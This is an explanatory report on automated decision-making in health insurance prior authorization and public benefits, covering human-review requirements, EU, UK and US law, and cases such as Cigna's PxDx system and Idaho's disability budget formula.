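# Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in Healthcare and Public Benefits

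## How automated systems take part in decisions about care and benefits

Health insurers, hospitals and welfare agencies use software at many points in deciding who gets treatment, payment or support. Some of this software does clerical work, such as turning a faxed form into searchable text. Decision support software gives a score, a summary or a recommendation to the person responsible for deciding, and other software makes the decision itself.

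An automated decision is one that software makes without meaningful human review, which requires a reviewer with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. Statutes and courts define the term differently, but under any of their definitions, a clinician's or caseworker's name on a file does not show whether a decision was automated, because that person may have approved the software's output without examining the case (nominal sign-off). Determining this requires knowing what the software did at each step.

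### A prior authorization request

Prior authorization is the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before a treatment for the insurer to pay for it. Suppose a surgeon requests 14 sessions of physical therapy for a patient recovering from knee surgery. The patient belongs to a private plan that a state pays to run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, describes how such requests are handled from start to finish.

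Before sending anything to the plan, the surgeon's office may use software to fill in the form from the patient's electronic record, predict the plan's answer and draft the letter arguing for the treatment. According to a case report that MACPAC cites, a language model cut the time one orthopaedic practice took to draft such a letter from one or two hours to ten minutes.

At the plan, software converts the request into structured data and routes it by type, sending a prescription to a pharmacist, for example. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically denies requests at this stage on administrative grounds, such as an incomplete form, and directs the provider to resubmit.

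The clinical test is medical necessity, meaning whether the treatment is appropriate for the patient's condition. Software compares the diagnosis and the number of sessions with the plan's criteria. If everything fits, some plans let the system approve the request without human review, which is an automated decision in the patient's favor. If something does not fit, the system refers the file to a reviewer, the clinician who checks its output before the decision takes effect. She may read the whole record or start from a summary that software has compiled, sometimes with a recommendation. If she allows 10 sessions and refuses four, that is an adverse decision, a term that covers cuts, delays and suspensions as well as outright denials. Software may then draft the letter to the patient and, if the patient appeals, help one side write the appeal and the other side answer it.

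A federal rule has cut the time Medicaid plans have for a standard prior authorization decision from 14 days to 7, and requires insurers to open electronic connections for these requests by 1 January 2027. MACPAC does not count the connections as automation because they only carry data, but they deliver requests in a form that other software can process without anyone retyping them. Heath (2026), in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, reported in November that most insurers were still struggling to connect their systems.

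### A claim for public benefits

Suppose a warehouse worker with irregular hours applies in January 2027 for Medicaid and for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme that states administer. From that month, a 2025 law requires many adults to work or do a similar activity to get Medicaid, unless they qualify for an exemption. For *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026) asked the 43 states that must apply this requirement how they would check it.

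The worker fills in an online form, and the state's system matches her answers against other records. Thirty-one states plan to use income data from SNAP or cash assistance, and 25 plan to use employers' quarterly wage reports. If a record shows enough work, software can mark the condition as met, and nobody asks her for anything more. But wage data arrive late, so her last month may be missing. State officials estimated that matching could settle the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees subject to the rule, but they had little information about the others.

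The others have to send documents. Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI* reports that New Mexico intends to use AI to help verify pay stubs, volunteers' timesheets and class schedules. *AI in Medicaid*, a presentation published by the National Conference of State Legislatures, proposes tools that copy figures from documents into the case file, which eligibility staff now do by hand. Two states plan to have AI search medical claims for codes showing that a person is too ill for the work rule to apply. A caseworker then makes a decision based on what is in the file.

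The SNAP claim may also go through a predictive model, which can score the chance that the payment is wrong and flag high-scoring cases for a second look. Michigan has begun using an AI tool that helps employees review files line by line before the money goes out, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). As of August 2025, SNAP policy did not allow AI to make the decision itself, according to the American Public Human Services Association's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025). A flag can still delay an eligible household's food benefits while somebody checks the case.

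The two processes differ in who has to deal with an unresolved case. A clinician working for the plan has to examine the therapy request if software cannot approve it. If software cannot confirm the worker's hours, however, the worker has to resolve the problem herself, and she may lose her coverage because of a missing document even though no one has judged her ineligible.

### Rules, scores and language models

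A rules-based algorithm is a flow chart of if-then statements that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might approve up to 12 sessions if the patient has a certain diagnosis and had the operation within the past six weeks. The same data always produce the same answer, and anyone who has the rules can trace the reasons for a decision, so errors can be found. An advocate for beneficiaries told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm had led to denials of care for large numbers of people.

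Vendors often refuse to show the rules they own, and an agency may not understand the rules it runs. Kevin De Liban, who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). De Liban eventually worked out the logic himself. The output of a rule also doesn't show what the rule leaves out. A rule that allows 12 sessions gives the same number to a patient who lives alone up three flights of stairs as to one with a spouse at home.

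Predictive models use patterns in past cases to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a benefit claim contains an error. Given enough cases with known answers, an outside auditor can measure a model's general performance, for example by calculating the false positive rate, the share of people with correct claims whom the system wrongly flags. An individual result is much harder to understand, since a score of 0.83 gives a claimant nothing specific to dispute. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes insurers' tools that learn from earlier claims to predict coverage decisions. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that such training treats an insurer's past denials as correct, including the wrongful ones.

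Language models, the technology behind chatbots, extract facts from records, summarize files, answer caseworkers' questions about policy manuals and draft letters. Their output is easy to read, and a reader can check each sentence against the source, but omissions are harder to spot. A reviewer with a one-page summary of a 200-page record cannot tell from the summary that a therapist's warning is missing. Mello and colleagues also worry that a summary may suggest the "right" answer before the review begins, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

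Many processes combine these tools, and the combination can be harder to inspect than any one of them. If a language model reads the wrong operation date from a scanned note and a fixed rule then uses that date, the rule's trace will show no error.

### Why approvals and adverse decisions carry different risks

When an insurer or agency wrongly approves a request, it bears most of the cost and has the records to detect the error, though the patient is sometimes exposed to treatment that does no good. The person who made the request bears the harm of a wrong adverse decision. The Los Angeles Times article *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer, whose insurer paid for tests to see whether she could have a liver transplant and then refused several times to cover the operation. She eventually won with an appeal that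 a company wrote with the help of AI.

Mistakes of this kind come to light mainly when people appeal, and few do. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers, which run private Medicare plans for older and disabled Americans, denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. A reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the first decision was wrong given the information the insurer had, because the original request may have lacked a document. The reversal rate also can't be applied to the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

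Because of this difference in risk, health insurance systems are usually designed so that software may approve a request or refer it to a person, but only a person may deny it. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed described their clinical systems this way, and by December 2025 six states had passed laws requiring human review of adverse decisions. How well this design protects people depends on the quality of the review. The software has already approved the clear cases, so the reviewer knows that any request she sees failed some test. Referral also delays the decision, and a patient who needs treatment may not be able to wait.

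Welfare agencies have stronger reasons to avoid payment errors because the same 2025 law will make states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, with the share depending on how often they pay the wrong amount. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, from July 2026, draws on a survey in which 15 states said they had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time in order to concentrate on accuracy.

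The people involved in a decision need different things. The patient or claimant needs the result, a way to challenge it, and a reason specific enough to respond to, such as "the file contains no operation note" rather than "criteria not met." The patient's doctor needs to know the criterion and what evidence would satisfy it. The reviewer or caseworker needs the original documents alongside the software's output, and some idea of which cases the software tends to get wrong.

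Much of this information is explanation, an account of why the system gave a particular result in a particular case. Regulators rely more on system disclosure, which is information about how a system works and performs in general. It includes which tools a plan uses, how their results differ between groups of people, and how often reviewers change a recommendation before the decision goes out (the override rate). Regulators have little of this information. No federal rule requires states to ask Medicaid plans whether they use automation, and interviewees told MACPAC that a state might notice it only if denial figures changed.

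### How widely insurers and agencies use such systems

The best-known figures come from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance commissioners. Sixteen states surveyed 93 large insurers, with answers due in January 2025. Of these insurers, 78 (84%) used AI for some purpose. Mello and colleagues report from the same survey that 37% used it for prior authorization, 44% for processing claims and 56% for managing the use of care more broadly.

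Those last three percentages probably overstate use at the time. The association counted 18 insurers with AI for prior authorization in production and 16 that expected to have it within a year. The figure of 37% of 93 insurers matches only the sum of the two groups, and the same addition reproduces the other two percentages. However, 29 insurers said in answer to a different question that they had AI in production to review approval requests in the individual market alone. The survey therefore supports an estimate of either a fifth or nearly a third of insurers, depending on which answer one trusts. Both answers are almost two years old, and later overviews such as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) repeat the survey's results without updating them.

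The gap between approving and denying is clearer. Four insurers had AI in production to review requests for denial, compared with those 29 for approval. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) also counts insurers still planning or exploring these uses, and the pattern holds in every type of plan. In large-group insurance, for example, this wider count is 45 for approval and 5 for denial. The insurers described their own systems. The survey also left out fixed scorecards and pre-programmed rules, the kind of tool that MACPAC found most often in Medicaid, so it misses much of the automation that patients encounter.

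Of the 39 state SNAP agencies that answered APHSA's survey in May and June 2026, 32 were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors. Sixteen already had tools that flag high-risk cases, and 21 used predictive analytics to find such cases. Tolbert and colleagues found that in early 2026, six states planned to use AI for the Medicaid work rules and another 21 were undecided. Code for America judged in its *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) that most states were still at an early stage and very few had built AI fully into their core operations.

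### The case for automation and the worry about it

The clearest argument for automating these decisions is speed. More than 90% of requests to Medicare Advantage plans are approved in full, so when a patient waits a week for a decision, the delay usually serves no purpose. Vendors report median approval times as low as 29 seconds for some automated requests. When software handles the simple cases, staff can spend more time on the difficult ones. Welfare agencies need this help because they will have to check eligibility more often, and many cannot easily hire.

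Consistency is another reason given for automation. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that denial rates in 2025 ranged from 2% at one insurer to 25% at another. Differences in patients and in the services that need approval may explain some of that spread, but Mello and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers and older algorithms already get many coverage decisions wrong. Insurers also point to cost, defending prior authorization as a check on overtreatment, which by one estimate wastes up to $100 billion a year.

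The cost of reviewing care has limited how much of it insurers question, so cheaper automated review could lead to more reviews and more denials. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 61% of physicians said they were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials. A Senate subcommittee found that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that were denied rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 at one or more Medicare Advantage insurers, while automation was being introduced. Other changes at the insurer could explain the rise. MACPAC, citing work by Mello and colleagues, notes that no study has yet compared denials, or wrongful denials, with and without automation.

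## Deciding whether a person or the system made the decision

Whether a decision was automated affects what rights the patient or claimant has and, in some places, whether the decision was lawful. The organization that runs the system usually makes this classification itself. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitized personal data reported using automated decision-making, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO noted that many organizations call their systems "decision support", because a system with meaningful human involvement falls outside the legal definition of automated decision-making.

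The legal tests differ between countries and sometimes between neighboring states. Applied to a real workflow, they come down to five questions:

- How often does the final result follow the software's output? This matters most under EU data protection law.
- What did the reviewer examine, and was she free to reach a different result? UK law depends largely on this.
- What is the software for, and is it AI or a set of fixed rules? The EU's AI Act and some American state laws apply only to certain answers.
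- Does a statute or an insurance contract name the kind of person who must decide? California's statute does, and so did the contracts in the Cigna case.
- Did the decision take account of this patient's own record? In the United States, private Medicare plans have to be able to answer yes.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. European regulators give the refusal of a housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, and count decisions on access to health services as similarly significant. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

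An organization may let software decide under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. Decisions that use health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer can hardly judge a medical claim without health data, so it can rarely rely on the contract exception alone.

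The word "solely" seems to let organizations avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice partly ruled this out in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, sent it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

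The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would be accountable for the score, because the bank could not explain a number it had not calculated and SCHUFA could refuse to explain it on the ground that it had not made a decision.

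Suppose a welfare agency buys a fraud score from a vendor and suspends payments to nearly everyone above the cut-off. By the same reasoning, the score is the decision, even though a caseworker enters each suspension. The ruling concerns contracts, so extending it to public benefits is an inference, but the gap in protection that worried the Court would be just as wide there.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a low override rate is ambiguous. Reviewers who agree with a score 97% of the time may be copying it, or the score may be right 97% of the time. According to an early ICO post, described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. To prove human involvement, an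 agency therefore needs evidence of both what its reviewers examined and how often they disagreed with the system.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU data law that would have rewritten Article 22 of the GDPR as a statement that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, counted this among the changes to the GDPR's core structure. It welcomed the change's removal from the first compromise text of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate.

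The second compromise text also keeps the present structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions, according to an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It does loosen the contract exception. According to a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), a company may rely on that exception even where a human could have taken the decision. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive. This would help a private insurer that wants to automate routine decisions, but it does not change the separate condition for health data.

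None of this is law yet, so for now Article 22 applies as it stands. The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

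### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. Under Article 22B, automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information need explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest, much as in the EU.

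Other significant automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organization provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The test for whether a person or the system made the decision is thus nearly the same as in the EU, but the consequences differ. An EU welfare agency that turns out to have automated its decisions needs one of the exceptions, whereas a British agency that used no sensitive data mainly has to provide the safeguards.

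The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published in March, is draft guidance on these articles. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* sets out the draft's three steps: a system must be making a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and it must be solely automated. The human contribution has to come "in the taking of the decision", according to the draft as quoted in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*. By that wording, neither a clerk who types in the claimant's income nor an engineer who maintains the software makes the later refusal a human decision.

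The person's involvement must also be active and more than token, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. An earlier ICO explanation gives more concrete conditions, citing the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators. A reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. The Board wrote this about reviews that people request after an automated decision, but the ICO considered the conditions similar for a reviewer who acts before the decision takes effect.

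Under the draft, the provisions don't cover systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as a payment system that accepts or declines cards by type, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. This exclusion could matter a great deal for welfare, because an agency might argue that software applying a published income limit is no different. Yet fixed rules can do serious harm, as the Arkansas home care algorithm did. Assessing how much help a disabled person needs is also very different from recognizing a type of bank card, so an agency that relied on the exclusion for such an assessment would be taking a risk.

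The draft guidance also covers decisions that affect some people more seriously than others. A frozen bank account may be a nuisance for one customer and leave another without food. If an organization cannot reliably tell who would be more seriously affected, the draft encourages it to apply the safeguards to everyone. A benefits agency that suspends payments during a fraud check faces much the same problem.

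The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to the ICO (2026). In August, Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator planned to issue the final version that summer. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. The Information Commission is now responsible for both the final version and the code, having replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The tests above come from the draft, so an organization using them should check them against the final text.

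### What the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. Article 14 already requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients. Under a separate rule, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

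A private health insurer's claims software doesn't clearly fit any of these descriptions. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing, but deciding whether to pay for a particular operation is neither. The same software would probably be high-risk if a public health scheme used it, because the scheme decides on access to a public service.

Software that only carries out rules written entirely by people is not AI under the Act, so it cannot be high-risk. A system on the list is also not high-risk if it performs a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents by type, and does not materially influence the decision. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so a fraud score for individual claimants stays high-risk even if a caseworker looks at every case.

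These duties do not apply yet. The Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to delay them, as the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The amendment took effect in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits and insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

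### American rules on who may deny care

American law has no general counterpart to Article 22. States regulate insurers' denials directly, and their statutes follow different designs.

Nebraska prohibits insurers from using an AI-based algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. This rule is easy to comply with because an insurer can argue that a doctor's approval is a second basis, even if the doctor approved the decision because the algorithm recommended it. Whether that argument works depends on how a regulator or court reads "basis", and the statute does not say how much the doctor must do.

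Other states specify who has to decide. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. A law in force since January 2025 adds that software tools may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas goes further in one respect, because it bars automated systems from making an adverse decision even "partly". This leaves open whether a recommendation is part of making a decision or only something the doctor consults.

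State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds, and most Americans with insurance through their job are in plans of this kind. Medicare Advantage plans come under federal rules instead.

Since 2024 those rules have required the plans to judge medical necessity by the patient's own circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, for example, but may not end her care based on that prediction alone. A separate rule requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial before the plan issues it. A plan that meets this requirement can still break the rule on individual circumstances if the professional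 looks only at what happened to similar patients.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in general. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so insurers remain bound unless a court strikes a law down or Congress overrides it. Statutes that require a clinician to decide are probably the hardest to challenge as AI laws, since California's original rule, for example, does not mention software.

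### The Cigna PxDx case

The most detailed court ruling so far on nominal sign-off in health insurance concerns PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica revealed how Cigna used the system, and a group of patients sued that July. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) sets out their allegations and the judge's view of them.

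According to the complaint, PxDx compared each claim with preset criteria. If the treatment did not match, the claim went into a batch of hundreds or thousands, and a Cigna doctor denied the whole batch on medical grounds without opening any patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials. The plaintiffs allege that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time.

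Cigna has publicly defended the system as simple sorting technology that does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It has also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. Patients can still receive an unexpected bill.

Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity. In court, Cigna argued that medical directors had done so, because the plaintiffs' own complaint described doctors using the algorithm to deny claims.

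Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025. Even assuming he should defer to Cigna's interpretation of its own plans, he found it unreasonable. Cigna in effect read the promise as satisfied when an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plans' plain language. He applied the same reasoning to California's rule that only a licensed professional may deny care. On the facts alleged, the algorithm denied the requests, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case cannot even oversee it.

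Cigna also argued that federal law on employee benefits overrides the California statute. The judge held that it does not, because the statute regulates insurance. Under the statute, Californians can no longer accept medical decisions by "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional in exchange for a lower premium. The judge's reasoning could help other states defend similar laws, although a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

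The ruling has narrower effects than the phrase about the button suggests. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation if proved. The ruling therefore contains no finding that doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim or that Cigna wrongly refused to pay for anyone's treatment. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment, but allowed them to try again.

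Three of the six also lost the right to challenge the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer said under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three patients. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed the algorithm's role, but they had no evidence to contradict the statement. A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article seven years later. The judge ruled that his claim under California law came too late. After the order, three plaintiffs could still sue over Cigna's duty to follow its plans, and two of them also had a claim under California law.

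On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026). They argued that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case. Approval would settle who is in the lawsuit but leave the question of who made the decisions for trial.

### Three workflows under the different tests

The following examples are invented, and each is tested as if it took place in every jurisdiction in turn.

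A private insurer's software uses fixed rules to compare the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis. A medical director denies the mismatched claims in batches of 200 without opening the files.

A welfare agency uses a predictive model to score claims for fraud. A caseworker opens each high-scoring claim and may pay or suspend it. She suspends 96 of every 100 and records no reasons.

A private insurer's language model summarizes a patient's 200-page record and recommends paying for 10 of the 14 therapy sessions requested. A physician reads the summary, checks the record where something seems unclear, writes her own reasons and follows the recommendation. She changes about 15% of the recommendations she receives. This summary omits a therapist's warning that the patient falls on stairs, and she does not see it.

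| Test | Batch | Score | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Automated | Probably automated | Probably a human decision |
| UK Article 22A, with the draft guidance | No meaningful involvement, but perhaps outside the rules | Probably automated | Probably a human decision |
| EU AI Act | Not AI | High-risk | Not clearly listed for a private insurer |
| AI may not be the "sole basis" (Nebraska) | Perhaps not covered, as the tool is not AI | Not covered | Allowed |
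| A clinician must decide (California) | Violation | Not covered | Probably allowed |
| Individual circumstances (Medicare Advantage) | Violation | Not covered | Possible violation |

The tests differ most on the batch, which has the least human review of the three. California's rule covers it because the rule concerns the doctor's work, whatever tool she used. Laws written about AI may not cover it, since the software only follows rules that people wrote. The UK draft could also exclude it if the regulator accepted that matching a diagnosis to a procedure is merely applying a rule. An insurer could therefore fall outside several laws by replacing a learned model with a fixed list, even if it kept the same 200-at-a-time approval.

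The difficulty with the score is proving whether the caseworker or the model makes the decision. The caseworker opens every file and can approve payment, so the agency will call the model decision support. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, her 96% agreement with the score suggests that the score decides. The agency could answer that she agrees because the model is accurate, but without recorded reasons it cannot show that she assessed anything. American rules on medical denials do not apply because no medical treatment is at stake. If the claim were for SNAP, the federal policy against letting AI make the decision would apply and raise the same question about what the caseworker contributed.

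The physician in the summary workflow has the authority to disagree and sometimes does, and her written reasons are evidence that she really assesses the cases. Under most of the tests, the decision would count as hers. But a Medicare Advantage plan has to consider the clinical notes, which included the therapist's warning. The plan might reply that she had access to the full record. To find out whether the omission affected the result, someone would have to give her the missing note and ask whether she would still refuse the last four sessions.

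## Telling the affected person what was decided and why

The patient in the last example knows that she falls on the stairs. If the insurer's letter listed the facts behind its refusal to pay for her last four therapy sessions, she could see that her falls were missing and ask her therapist for a note about them. She would not know what to correct if the letter contained only the words "not medically necessary."

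A notice of an adverse decision should let its reader understand what the insurer or agency decided, spot a wrong or missing fact, and determine whether and how to contest the decision. American courts have developed this duty since 1970, mostly in cases about welfare and Medicaid, and have applied it to budget formulas and eligibility software. European data protection law has similar requirements.

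### Goldberg v. Kelly

In the late 1960s, a group of welfare recipients sued New York City over a procedure that let it stop a family's payments before anyone in the family had spoken to the official who made the final decision. A caseworker who doubted a family's eligibility first discussed those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons and allowed seven days to request a review on paper.

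In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the city had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. The Constitution guarantees due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes away something a person is entitled to. Before welfare payments are stopped, this includes "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons". The recipients were challenging decisions they said were based on wrong facts or misapplied rules, and nobody can challenge such a decision without knowing what the agency relied on. Justice Hugo Black objected in a dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible and could rarely recover the money. The majority accepted this risk because an eligible person who loses her aid may have nothing to live on while she waits for a hearing.

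In *Goldberg*, the Court found no fault with the city's letter, which came with a personal conversation. It thought this combination was probably the most effective way to inform recipients. An agency that automates the process often keeps the letter but drops the conversation, so the letter has to include what the caseworker used to explain. Because due process binds only the government, *Goldberg* protects people on Medicaid but not, for example, employees whose company buys private insurance.

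### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho pays for support at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. An assessor interviews the participant and usually a relative or guardian, records needs such as help with feeding and dressing, and enters the answers into software. The software starts with a fixed dollar amount and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one participant in 2011, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. After further adjustments, the total became the limit on her support for the year, according to Idaho's federal district court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016).

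The state had changed the formula that July. It cut the starting amount from $54,965.65, reweighted the answers, and stopped counting a participant's need for help with mobility. Many budgets fell. The notices mentioned a needs inventory and a review of the case file, then gave the new amount without explaining the cut. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the participants' lawyers, the state called its reasons "trade secrets".

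In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), Idaho argued that a lower budget was only a calculation and that nobody lost anything until the state approved a plan of services. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument because the budget effectively capped the services a participant could receive. The SCHUFA ruling used similar reasoning about a credit score. The Ninth Circuit also held that an agency must give its reason in enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense", and that Idaho's notices had failed to do so.

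In 2012 the state proposed attaching each participant's calculation and needs inventory to the notice, but the district court refused to approve the proposal. Participants could have checked the arithmetic, but they still would not have known why the total was lower than the year before. The assessor might have recorded that they needed less help, or the state might have changed the weights.

The state's third proposal had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected this too, in 2016, because an assessor could tick the box based on someone else's remark, and the participant would not know whose remark to challenge. The judge suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a written explanation whenever the assessor ticked the box for verifying.

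Participants also needed access to the assessment. Their scores came from a copyrighted booklet, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to make the state produce the booklet. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would prepare their answers in advance. Winmill found that the risk of error outweighed these concerns, which a confidentiality order could largely address. He told the state to make a plan for letting participants use the relevant pages in appeals. The state separately agreed to open its budget formulas to participants and the public. The court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) deals with a later dispute over the manual for another assessment tool.

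The formula made enough mistakes for these details to matter. The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with to build the formula. State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the state ended staff reviews of the formula's figures, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed.

Many participants would have needed help even with a good notice. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, and almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. Winmill therefore ordered the state to plan how to find a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut.

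### Arkansas and notice to the public

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set hours of home care. The state then began using a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups by their answers in an assessment. The group largely determines the hours. Seven recipients sued a year later, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. They alleged that the change had cut hours by an average of 43%, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favor in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

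In the main ruling, issued in May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had adopted the new rules without adequate public notice, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted them properly (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula*, 2018). Recipients had not received a usable explanation either, because for a long time nobody on the state's staff could give one.

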